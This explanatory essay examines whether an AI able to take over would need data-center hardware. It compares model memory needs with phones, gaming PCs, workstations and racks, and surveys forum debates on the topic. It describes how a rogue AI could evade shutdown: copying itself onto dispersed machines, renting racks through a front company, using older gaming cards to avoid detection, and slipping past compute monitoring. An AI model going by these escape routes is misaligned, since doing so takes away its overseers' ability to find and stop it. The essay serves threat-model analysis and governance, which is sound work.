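# Does an AI capable of takeover need frontier-scale hardware?

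## What it takes to run an AI model, and which model matters

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run on specialized computers that cost millions of dollars each and sit in large data centers. Some people find this reassuring because an AI that escaped human control would still need such machines to keep running. The machines have known owners and use a lot of electricity, so people could find them and switch them off.

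The objection is that today's best model may be far more capable than it needs to be to do grave harm. The relevant hardware is whatever the least capable model that could pose serious danger needs. If a much smaller model would be enough, it might run on a home computer, and nobody can find and switch off every home computer.

The harm considered here is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A rogue AI is one acting outside the control of its developer or any other human operator. Going rogue requires much less capability than taking over, since a rogue AI might only be able to send spam. The danger threshold is somewhere between the two. It is the lowest level of capability at which an AI could contribute seriously to a takeover, and people disagree widely about where it is.

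### Weights, tokens and the difference between running and training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a model this way after it has been trained is called inference.

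The weights do not change during inference, so a finished model is just a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A 500-gigabyte file takes a little over an hour to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Some developers publish their files, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep theirs secret, so the weights reach an outside machine only if someone steals or leaks them or the model itself escapes.

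To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict enormous amounts of text, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, compared with two at inference. Engineers measure computing speed in these operations per second, or FLOP/s.

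Training a model takes far more computation than generating an answer with it. Training a model that has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations. A gaming card sustaining 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 570 years. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^13 operations, which is less than a second of arithmetic on the same card. The actual wait is longer, mainly because the card must also fetch the weights from memory.

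Training also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep several extra numbers for each weight while adjusting it. By HP's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *A new $132,000 desktop workstation crams 748GB of memory and liquid cooling*, one office-sized machine can run models of up to one trillion parameters but can adjust only models of up to 100 billion.

Training a dangerous model could require a data center even if a machine under a desk could run it. Any reassurance from hardware requirements is mainly about running the model, because training has to happen only once, possibly in a data center its owner fully controls, and the model file can be moved afterward. Training also matters because of distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is one way a small model can gain an ability that first appeared in a huge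 one.

Many recent models use only a small share of their weights for each token. A routing step selects these weights, which are called the active parameters. Qwen3 30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active (the "A3B" in its name). Each token therefore takes about a tenth of the arithmetic that using all 30 billion would. The machine still has to keep all 30 billion in quickly accessible memory, because the next token may need any of them. Whether a model fits on a machine thus depends on its total parameters, while how fast it runs there depends more on its active parameters.

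### The memory rule

Each weight takes up a certain number of bits. Developers have commonly trained with 16 bits per weight, but a model still works if its owner stores the weights more coarsely. Quantization means storing them with fewer bits each, so that the model fits in less memory at some cost in quality. Four bits is a common choice for people running large models on their own machines. The memory a model needs is then:

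memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus working memory for the text being processed

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 4 bits each parameter takes half a byte, which gives for the weights alone:

- 30 billion parameters: 15 gigabytes (GB)
- 1 trillion parameters: 500 GB
- 10 trillion parameters: 5 terabytes (TB), or 5,000 GB

The leading developers mostly don't disclose the sizes of their models. Outside observers have guessed that the largest models of 2026 have about ten trillion parameters, so the last line is only a rough estimate for the frontier.

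The rule slightly underestimates the memory a model needs. Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so its weights should take 408 GB at 4 bits each. The 4-bit version actually takes about 493 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. That is a fifth more, or 4.8 bits per parameter on average. Formats of this kind store a scaling factor with every small block of weights, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, 6 TB is therefore a safer estimate than 5 TB. An error of this size makes little difference when the models being compared differ in size by a factor of 300.

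Besides its weights, a model needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for each token it has read or written, so the computer does not have to reprocess the whole text before every new token. In a fairly typical design for a 30-billion-parameter model, with 48 layers that each keep 1,024 numbers per token at two bytes per number, this store grows by about 0.1 MB per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a shortish novel, then needs about 10 GB on top of the weights.

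When a machine runs several copies of a model at once, the copies can share a single set of weights, but each needs its own working memory. A second copy on the same machine therefore needs much less memory than the first, which matters for any scenario in which an AI copies itself.

### A ladder of machines

A model's hardware footprint is the memory, computing speed and number of machines needed to run it at a useful speed. Memory is the first thing to check, because a model that does not fit in memory will hardly run at all, and because the memory requirement is the easiest to look up.

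Phones have the least memory. Most current ones have between 8 and 16 GB, which a model has to share with the operating system and other apps. That leaves room for a model of several billion parameters.

The next option is a gaming PC, which runs the model on its graphics card. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification lists 32 GB of memory for the company's top gaming card. That is enough for a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with room left to process a novel. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that the card's lowest price at Newegg, an American retailer, was $6,599 on November 15, 2026. It had once sold for under $2,000. Demand from AI data centers has made memory chips scarce, raising the prices of the chips and of all the smaller machines that use them. As a result, the gaming card now costs more than a small desktop computer built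 for AI that has twice as much memory, though the desktop's memory is slower. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, gives a starting price of $4,999 for the 64 GB desktop.

Much of the argument depends on workstations with very large memories. Apple (2026) announced a version of its Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB and advertised it for running "enormous LLMs [large language models] entirely on device". TechRadar reports that it costs at least $22,299, whereas the previous model with the same memory cost $9,499 in March 2025. Muse Spark Open does not quite fit on one 512 GB machine, because its 493 GB of weights leave too little room for working memory. Meta's setup guide calls for two of the 512 GB machines or four with 256 GB, and the four smaller ones cost about $43,000 at Apple's prices. The HP workstation has more memory, at 748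 GB, and costs $132,000. TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* describes a competitor with the same processor and amount of memory for a little over $90,000.

The data-center rack is the top tier of hardware. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, describes Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a cabinet like a large refrigerator, in which 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 ordinary processors work as one computer. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 a month to cloud companies. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated item by item that a rack costs about $9.1 million, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein's figures for the fast memory imply that each rack has about 20 TB. Rack prices are also rising. Analysts expect the next version, Rubin Ultra, to cost about $21 million a rack, compared with about $4 million for the older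 Blackwell Ultra, according to MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*.

A server with eight GPUs, for years the standard building block of AI computing, falls between the workstation and the rack. Bernstein's numbers give a rough price for one built from the same chips as the rack. Eight GPUs at $55,000 each would cost $440,000 before memory, networking and cooling, and a ninth of the whole rack's price would be about $1 million. The server would have about 2.3 TB of fast memory.

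The table compares these machines with model sizes. Its fourth column assumes 4.8 bits per parameter, as in Muse Spark Open, with a fifth of the memory kept free for the text and the system. This gives one trillion parameters for the HP workstation, which matches HP's own figure. The phone's entry is a rougher guess.

| Machine | Memory | Price in late 2026 | Largest model at 4 bits (parameters) | Dispersed hardware? |
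|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–16 GB | Hundreds of dollars and up | Under 10 billion | Yes, but very small |
| Gaming PC with a top card | 32 GB | $6,599 for the card | About 40 billion | Yes |
| Small AI desktop | 64 GB | $4,999 | About 85 billion | Yes |
| Large-memory workstation | 512 GB | $22,299 | About 680 billion | Yes |
| Top workstation | 748 GB | $91,000–132,000 | About 1 trillion | Yes |
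| Eight-chip server | About 2.3 TB | $0.5–1 million | About 3 trillion | If it stands in an office or laboratory |
| Data-center rack | About 20 TB | About $9 million | About 27 trillion | No |

Dispersed hardware means computers outside large data centers: gaming PCs, workstations, office servers and small clusters of these. Eight-chip servers are the borderline case because most are in data centers, but a university department or mid-sized company can own one and keep it in a back room.

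The rack's power and cooling needs put it on the far side of the line as much as its price does. It draws 220 kilowatts, about as much as 180 average American homes, and needs enough cooling to remove the heat that produces. The line may blur a little, because 박 reports that Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell seven racks ready-built in a shipping container, which a customer with a prepared site could have working in as little as 14 days. The container would still not be easy to hide, because it would draw about a megawatt and a half.

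### Which footprint counts

Let H(t) be the smallest hardware that can run a model at the danger threshold at time t, and let D(t) be the largest hardware requirement that dispersed hardware can meet at that time. The concentration of hardware is reassuring only while H(t) exceeds D(t).

H(t) is a minimum over models. Write F(m) for the hardware footprint of a model m, C(m) for its capability and T for the danger threshold. Then

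H(t) = the smallest F(m) among all models m that exist at time t and have C(m) ≥ T

The reassurance usually starts from the footprint of the current frontier model instead of H(t), but that footprint does not give the lower bound on H(t) that the reassurance needs. If the frontier model is above the threshold, it is one of the models over which the minimum is taken, so its footprint is an upper bound on H(t), and a smaller model might already be dangerous. If the frontier model is below the threshold, no existing model is dangerous and people are safe for now, but for a reason unrelated to hardware. The first model to cross the threshold later might be larger than today's frontier model or much smaller.

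Suppose the frontier model needs 6 TB and the best dispersed machine has 748 GB. The frontier model is then far too large to run on that machine. But if a 500-billion-parameter model, whose weights take about 300 GB, is also above the threshold, H(t) is well below D(t), even though the frontier model still needs 6 TB.

The first model to reach a given test score can be many times larger than that score requires. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of June 2023, has 1.8 trillion parameters, and reports that it scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 71% with about a fifty-eighth of the parameters. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The example also does not locate H(t), because answering exam questions is very different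 from carrying out a takeover.

People disagree about how each quantity changes over time. If the takeover threshold stays fixed and the weights of dangerous models survive, H(t) can only stay level or fall, because new models only add candidates for the minimum. The threshold may change, however, since better defenses would raise the capability that a takeover requires. D(t) tends to rise as people buy better machines. The memory shortage has slowed this by doubling or tripling the price of the same machine, but it has not taken away the computers people already own.

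D(t) also depends on whether several machines can run one model together. Fifteen 512 GB Mac Studios, which cost about $335,000 in total, have enough memory to hold a 10-trillion-parameter model, with some left over for the text it processes. If they can also run the model at a useful speed, D(t) is much larger than the capacity of the best single machine; otherwise it equals that capacity.

H(t) has to count all the hardware a dangerous system needs, at the speed and in the number of copies that make it dangerous. If one copy on one machine could do little, and a takeover would need ten thousand copies running continuously, then H(t) is the hardware for all ten thousand. Comparing H(t) with D(t) is also not enough to tell whether a rogue AI could be shut down. While H(t) exceeds D(t), someone still has to notice the rogue AI in the data center and be willing to cut the power. Once H(t) has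 fallen below D(t), a dangerous model still has to get onto dispersed machines, which is trivial if its weights are public and may be hard if they are not.

People who accept all of this still disagree about the value of H(t). Some think any AI able to contribute seriously to a takeover will need data centers, so H(t) will stay above D(t) for the foreseeable future. Others think a single consumer machine could be enough, given the right weights. A third group thinks the first dangerous models will need data centers but the hardware requirement will fall afterward, in which case the reassurance would hold only for a time.

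## The case that dangerous AI will need data centers

Few people have explained at length why the need for hardware would keep a dangerous AI contained. Most of the arguments are in comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and some of the clearest versions come from people who then reject them.

The argument that dangerous AI will need data centers rests on four claims. The first is that frontier models are enormous, and the second is that hard projects take more computing than a single copy of a model uses. The third is that a rogue AI would have to compete for computing with richer users. The fourth is that the first AI past the danger threshold will be so inefficient that it can barely run on the world's largest clusters, which are groups of machines linked closely enough to work on one task. Hardly anyone defends all four, and some who defend one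 of them do not expect the need for hardware to protect people for long.

### How large the frontier models are

Outsiders have to infer the sizes of the leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them from how many obscure facts each model knows. Earlier research found that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to know more rare facts. Li put about 1,300 questions to 93 open-weight models of known size, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what field a rarely cited computer scientist works in. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of a closed model from its score.

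Li's estimates are rough, with a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because they rest on only two open models. The method also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer, so Li treats the estimate of 236 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a lower bound.

Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates model sizes from the available hardware. Nesov assumes that developers build the largest models they can train and can run at an acceptable speed on their racks. Training compute sets the number of active parameters, and rack memory limits the total. For 2026, this gives a model with 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about that size.

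The table converts some of these estimates into memory at 4.8 bits per parameter, the rate for Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Estimate by | Parameters, in trillions (90% range) | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Li | 5.3 (1.7–17.1) | 3.2 TB (1.0–10.3 TB) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Li | 3.5 (1.1–11.2) | 2.1 TB (0.7–6.7 TB) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Li | 3.0 (0.9–9.6) | 1.8 TB (0.6–5.8 TB) |
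| Largest models of 2026 | Nesov | About 10 | 6 TB |

All of these models would fit in a single data-center rack, which has about 20 TB of memory. If Li's central estimate is right, GPT-5.5 Pro would also fit on two eight-chip servers. At the low end of its estimated range, Claude Fable 5 is only slightly too large for the best workstation. Big sites have thousands of racks because developers serve millions of users and train new models there.

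Some of the estimates may be too high. In December, Kaplan (2026) published part of Anthropic's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, Nesov lowered an estimate of the Opus 4 models' active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly double Li's estimate of the total parameters in Opus 4.8, which suggests that outsiders know little about the size of these models.

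Nesov expects the largest models to reach 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the 2028 model would take 144 TB, almost 200 times the memory of the best workstation today. Not every developer seems to be moving toward models that large. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) sets lower bounds on a model's size by checking how well it can continue famous texts. These bounds rise steeply with each generation for some developers but stay under a ceiling for others.

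Developers add parameters to frontier models because their machines can hold them. According to *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), OpenAI's computing then consisted mostly of eight-chip servers with 0.64 to 1.44 TB of memory, compared with 14 to 20 TB in the racks due in 2026, and the size of practical models grows with that memory. A frontier model's size therefore mainly reflects what its developer had the hardware to train and run, and is little evidence of how large a model must be to be dangerous.

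Much of a large model's size may also go to storing facts. Other researchers have found that models' ability per parameter on reasoning tests doubles about every three and a half months. Li found no clear sign of the same trend in the recall of rare facts across 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. Newer models recalled about as many rare facts as older ones of the same size. If that is right, developers can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but not rare facts. An AI attempting a takeover would need to know a great deal, but it could look up obscure facts such as the founding year of a museum, and a disk holding a large library costs very little. A defender of the size argument could answer that expertise consists partly of knowing thousands of small things without looking them up. That seems plausible for laboratory work, for example, but how much of this knowledge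 a takeover would need is an open question.

Models can also become much more capable without a better base model. Developers first train a base model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Prediction quality is only a rough proxy for size, but these results make it hard to argue that a dangerous level of ability requires a frontier-sized model just because today's most capable models are that large.

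### Hard projects need more than one copy

Models like o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers also run many copies of a model on the same problem as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Both add to the computing needed each time the model runs. GPT-5.5 Pro got less than one percentage point more of Li's facts right than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and Li suggests that the Pro versions' advantage comes from stronger training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

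By a rough calculation, a project with 10,000 agents would need a data center. Suppose a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 6 TB of a 20 TB rack, and each agent keeps 500,000 tokens in working memory at 0.2 MB per token, or 100 GB. The remaining 14 TB has room for 140 agents, so 10,000 agents would need about 70 racks. Those racks would cost roughly $640 million and draw more than 15 megawatts.

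AI research takes still more computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the rate at which AI software improves:

rate of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

The labor can come from people or from AI. Under this formula, a rogue group with as much labor as a leading company but a thousandth of the computing for experiments would progress about 22 times more slowly. It would need about 285 times as much labor to make up the difference, and AI labor itself requires computing. The exponents are uncertain, so the figure of 22 is only illustrative.

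Tadepalli applies the idea to Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's AI research to AI. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more computing for experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to below half. Tadepalli concludes that this favors regulations that restrict computing for research.

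However, ten thousand agents do not have to be in one building, because they coordinate by exchanging text, which a home internet connection can carry. If each copy fit on a gaming card, the project would need at most 10,000 cards, which could be spread across 10,000 homes. A large project therefore needs a data center only if each copy is also large, or if the project includes training big models, which normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. An AI that has to improve itself before it becomes dangerous depends more on data centers than one that is already capable enough. An AI could also use a hundredth of the agents and take longer, provided nobody stopped it in the meantime.

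### Outbidding richer users

A rogue AI owns no hardware at first, so it has to rent, buy or steal some. One LessWrong commenter argues that this will keep rogue models weak. The commenter says that running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on one's own equipment is so difficult and expensive that people who manage it become briefly famous online. A rogue AI would need similar equipment just to keep running, and it would have to compete for it with everyone else.

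The commenter mainly argues that what a model can achieve depends on how capable its competitors are. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could probably have made its owner a millionaire in 2011, when nobody else had anything close to it. A business that relied on GPT-3 today would quickly lose its customers to competitors with better models. Similarly, a small rogue model would compete for resources with much larger models funded by companies and governments.

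In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which should push up the price of renting chips.

But the leading companies do not use most of the hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Including the AI labs within Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though the leading labs' share may grow a lot within a few years. Most of the rest is presumably in data centers too, but it has many more owners, and a regulator who watched only the leading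 labs would miss it.

A rogue AI might also need very little computing power by these standards. A rack that costs $9.1 million and lasts five years costs $1.8 million a year plus electricity, about 1/22,000 of what Anthropic now spends. A front company with a few paying customers could earn that, and a cloud provider would have no obvious reason to scrutinize it more than other customers. Stealing the computing power would be cheaper, but the machines' owner might notice.

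Competition limits how many copies a rogue AI can run, and whether that makes it harmless depends on its goal. A business fails when a rival sells something better, but Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that starting a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of skill. Other people's larger models help only if somebody uses them for defense. High rack prices might even push a rogue AI toward hardware that large companies do not want, such as older gaming cards, which would make the AI harder to find.

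### The first dangerous AI may barely run

New technologies often start out inefficient, and some people expect the same of dangerous AI. Byrnes describes their argument in order to dispute it, and uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can do science about as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the argument, the first AGI will be so inefficient that it can just barely run on the biggest cluster available. More efficient versions will follow, but by then humanity will either have lost already or have trustworthy AGI to advise it. The outcome therefore depends on the first confrontation, which will happen on a few huge machines with known owners.

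This claim is about the first model to cross the danger threshold, whereas the parameter counts above describe only models that exist now. If the claim is true, H(t) starts far above D(t).

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI takeover, debated the underlying question in 2008. Hanson argued that a single small project was unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued in a later essay on takeoff speeds that weaker systems would transform the economy before a vastly more powerful one arrived. He has since added that AI efforts have become billion-dollar projects, so nine people taking over the world with AI seems, if anything, even less likely than it did in 2008.

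Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will need a giant cluster. People try many more ideas on small clusters than on large ones. If a future learning method improves with added computing much faster than today's methods do, a startup or university group could easily find it. The group might then bring the method to human level on whatever machines it had, instead of reworking it so that someone would pay to run it on the world's largest cluster. Byrnes expects such a method partly because the human brain seems to use one, and estimates from the brain's computing needs that a gaming PC could run it. In later writing, Byrnes adds that once the method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of work would be enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

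Greenblatt replied in a forum comment that any new method will have incomplete versions first, and that developers can combine these with existing language models or make up for their flaws with more hardware. Greenblatt also argued that moving from the lower end of human ability to the upper end and beyond takes time. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

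Part of the case rests on a comparison with the board game Go, where Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much computing raised a program's skill by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of human players' ability. For AI around the level of top humans, Greenblatt expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, going from a skilled human, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level at 7.5 would take about 40,000 times as much computing. Someone with a large cluster would therefore get through that range long before anyone with a gaming graphics card.

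Byrnes replied that the incomplete versions might do nothing that language models cannot already do. In that case they would attract little attention or money, and the time between the first impressive result and superintelligence would be short. The history of Go programs gives some support to both sides. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best in about 25 hours. Before that, however, Go programs had taken many years to improve through the human range.

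Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little or even hurt in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A university group testing it at the smaller scale would probably discard it. Davidson's point doesn't rule out the kind of method Byrnes has in mind, which is far better even on small machines, but it does mean that experiments on small clusters will miss some important improvements.

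Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument about methods that work partially before they work fully, which is how most of AI has developed so far. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than the optimists need. If a system in a big data center can automate AI research, people get a warning and some time to act on it, but that system could also find ways to run dangerous AI on less hardware.

Current practice also counts against the idea that the first dangerous AI will barely run on the largest clusters, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* puts a large 2026 training system at 400,000 chips, or about 5,500 racks. At 140 agents per rack, a developer that had just trained a dangerous model on such a system could run more than 700,000 agents on it, and someone who stole the weights could run 140 on a single rack.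 The first dangerous AI would strain the largest clusters only if it had to reason far longer than today's models do or run in enormous numbers.

Even training may not need the largest clusters. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 180 racks, or about 3% of a 400,000-chip system, could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. That still takes a data center, but not one of the few that are closely watched. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, if they aren't already.

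Nesov replied that this depends on how much training the dangerous abilities take, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions to the 10^26 figure. But Nesov guesses that new training methods from 2026 have made computing about three times as effective. If that is right and Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26.

### What the reassurance requires

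Hardware limits can contain a dangerous AI only if H(t) stays above D(t) or the project requires something that dispersed machines cannot do, such as training new frontier models. The margin on model size is not very wide. The best workstation can hold a model about a tenth the size of the largest ones by Nesov's estimate, and more than a quarter the size of Claude Fable 5 by Li's.

People would also have to find the rogue AI and shut it down. That could mean identifying one cloud customer on one rack among thousands, or stopping hundreds of thousands of copies that were doing useful work. For years, the dangerous model would also have to remain too large to run outside a data center, while researchers with more and more help from AI look for ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters.

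## The case that one consumer machine could be enough

The lowest estimates of the hardware that human-level AI needs come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much people could gain by improving algorithms without changing the hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Human programmers might not get that far, but Yudkowsky would not be surprised if they eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. They might need a hundred or a thousand years to come close.

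*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which quotes the exchange, found no written justification for either figure and gives two objections to the first. One is that an AI watching live video has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. At 640 by 480 pixels and 24 frames per second, that is about 7.4 million pixels a second, while a typical 286 ran at roughly 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and needed several cycles for most instructions. But blind people are generally intelligent, and an AI could do a lot of damage without live video.

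The other objection is about memory, and it is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a mind needs to know about the world. The chip is also too slow to work everything out from scratch each time. At 4 bits per parameter, 16 megabytes would hold a network of 32 million parameters, about the size of the networks that play superhuman chess. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* (2023) makes a similar argument about the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. A typical person's vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in that memory without compression.

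Yudkowsky comes closest to arguing for very low hardware requirements in two passages that Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics-card programming, quotes to dispute. In the first, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about how many operations or how much memory a mind needs. In the second, he argues that a good designer should need fewer operations in total than the brain uses, because a chip can do a billion sequential steps per second and a brain only about 100. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that modern chips get their computing power from billions of transistors working at the same time, and that a program running strictly one step at a time would waste nearly all of it.

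Paul Christiano made a more cautious version of the argument in 2018. A program needs much less than an insect's brain to beat people at chess, which was once thought to draw on the whole of human intelligence. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow would far surpass humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them. Cannell responds to such comparisons by arguing that board games are very simple worlds. A short program can predict everything that happens in Go, so a large network has nothing more to learn there and most of a human brain is wasted on it. Science probably makes better use of a brain than chess does, as Christiano also said, but nobody knows how much better.

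### From synapses to a gaming card

Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn what it implies about future AI, thinks the argument about 286s makes no practical difference. In his view, if a gaming PC can run AGI, the technology will be everywhere and nobody will be able to govern it, whether the PC is barely powerful enough or a thousand times more powerful than necessary. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* therefore focuses on a high-end gaming PC of January 2023 with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card. About 130,000 of these cards had already sold, apparently mostly to individuals.

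Byrnes gives a 75% chance that such a PC can run an AI that does science as well as von Neumann and thinks as fast as a human. The chance rises to 85% for a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 if the AI only has to think at least a fifth as fast as a human. Both figures assume that three years have passed since people widely learned how to build such an AI, or less if AIs help improve it. Neither is an estimate of when anyone will find the method, and both allow for a first version that needs much more hardware.

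The estimate starts from the brain because the brain shows how much computation is enough. Its cells, called neurons, send each other short electrical pulses, or spikes, through connections called synapses. Byrnes multiplies the number of synapses by the rate of spikes and the arithmetic each one is worth:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × about 1 operation per spike = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

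The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to the top of that range.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power supplied the method, used wider ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1 to 100 operations per spike. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the top end would take about 1,200 of the cards. Byrnes rejects the higher synapse count because it seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the well-connected ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The reason for counting one operation per spike is weaker because it relies partly on a model in which neurons in the cortex do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs. Byrnes strongly suspects that synapses also do other things.

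Byrnes nevertheless considers 10^14 FLOP/s very conservative, because nobody would have to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In December 2025, Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it exactly required a PC running at 3 gigahertz, but PCs running at 25 megahertz had played its games well enough in the 1990s.

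By analogy, Byrnes guesses that writing the brain's learning method directly for a chip would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but he doesn't justify the number. If it is right, the card needs only about 1% of its speed. The example is less encouraging in that even the rough imitations ran on PCs about eight times as fast as the original console.

Forecasters expected AGI to need much more computing power. In early 2023, 108 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 3,600 of the cards, for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. But the definition in their question required much less ability than von Neumann had. Byrnes suspects that an enormous language model could meet it by brute force. If so, the forecast may be right for that model but too high for a better method.

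### How much a person knows

Byrnes first estimated that everything an adult has learned fits in 10 GB or less. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which would compress to perhaps 100 GB. Byrnes guesses that it knows 100 times as much as any human about grammar, celebrity gossip, insects and the other things people write about, so a person's knowledge of those things would take about 1 GB. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB.

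The RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 GB per second, so it could read 10 GB 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough to match the speed of human thought.

The estimate implies that the brain stores only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which sounds implausibly low. Byrnes argues that synapses also calculate, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. One commenter objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes its conclusion. The hardest part of the question is how much capacity a human-level mind requires, and the estimate assumes that a language model from 2022 already has enough for human-level language.

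In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader brought up people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to 3 GB, but Peek also knew phone books, which compress badly.

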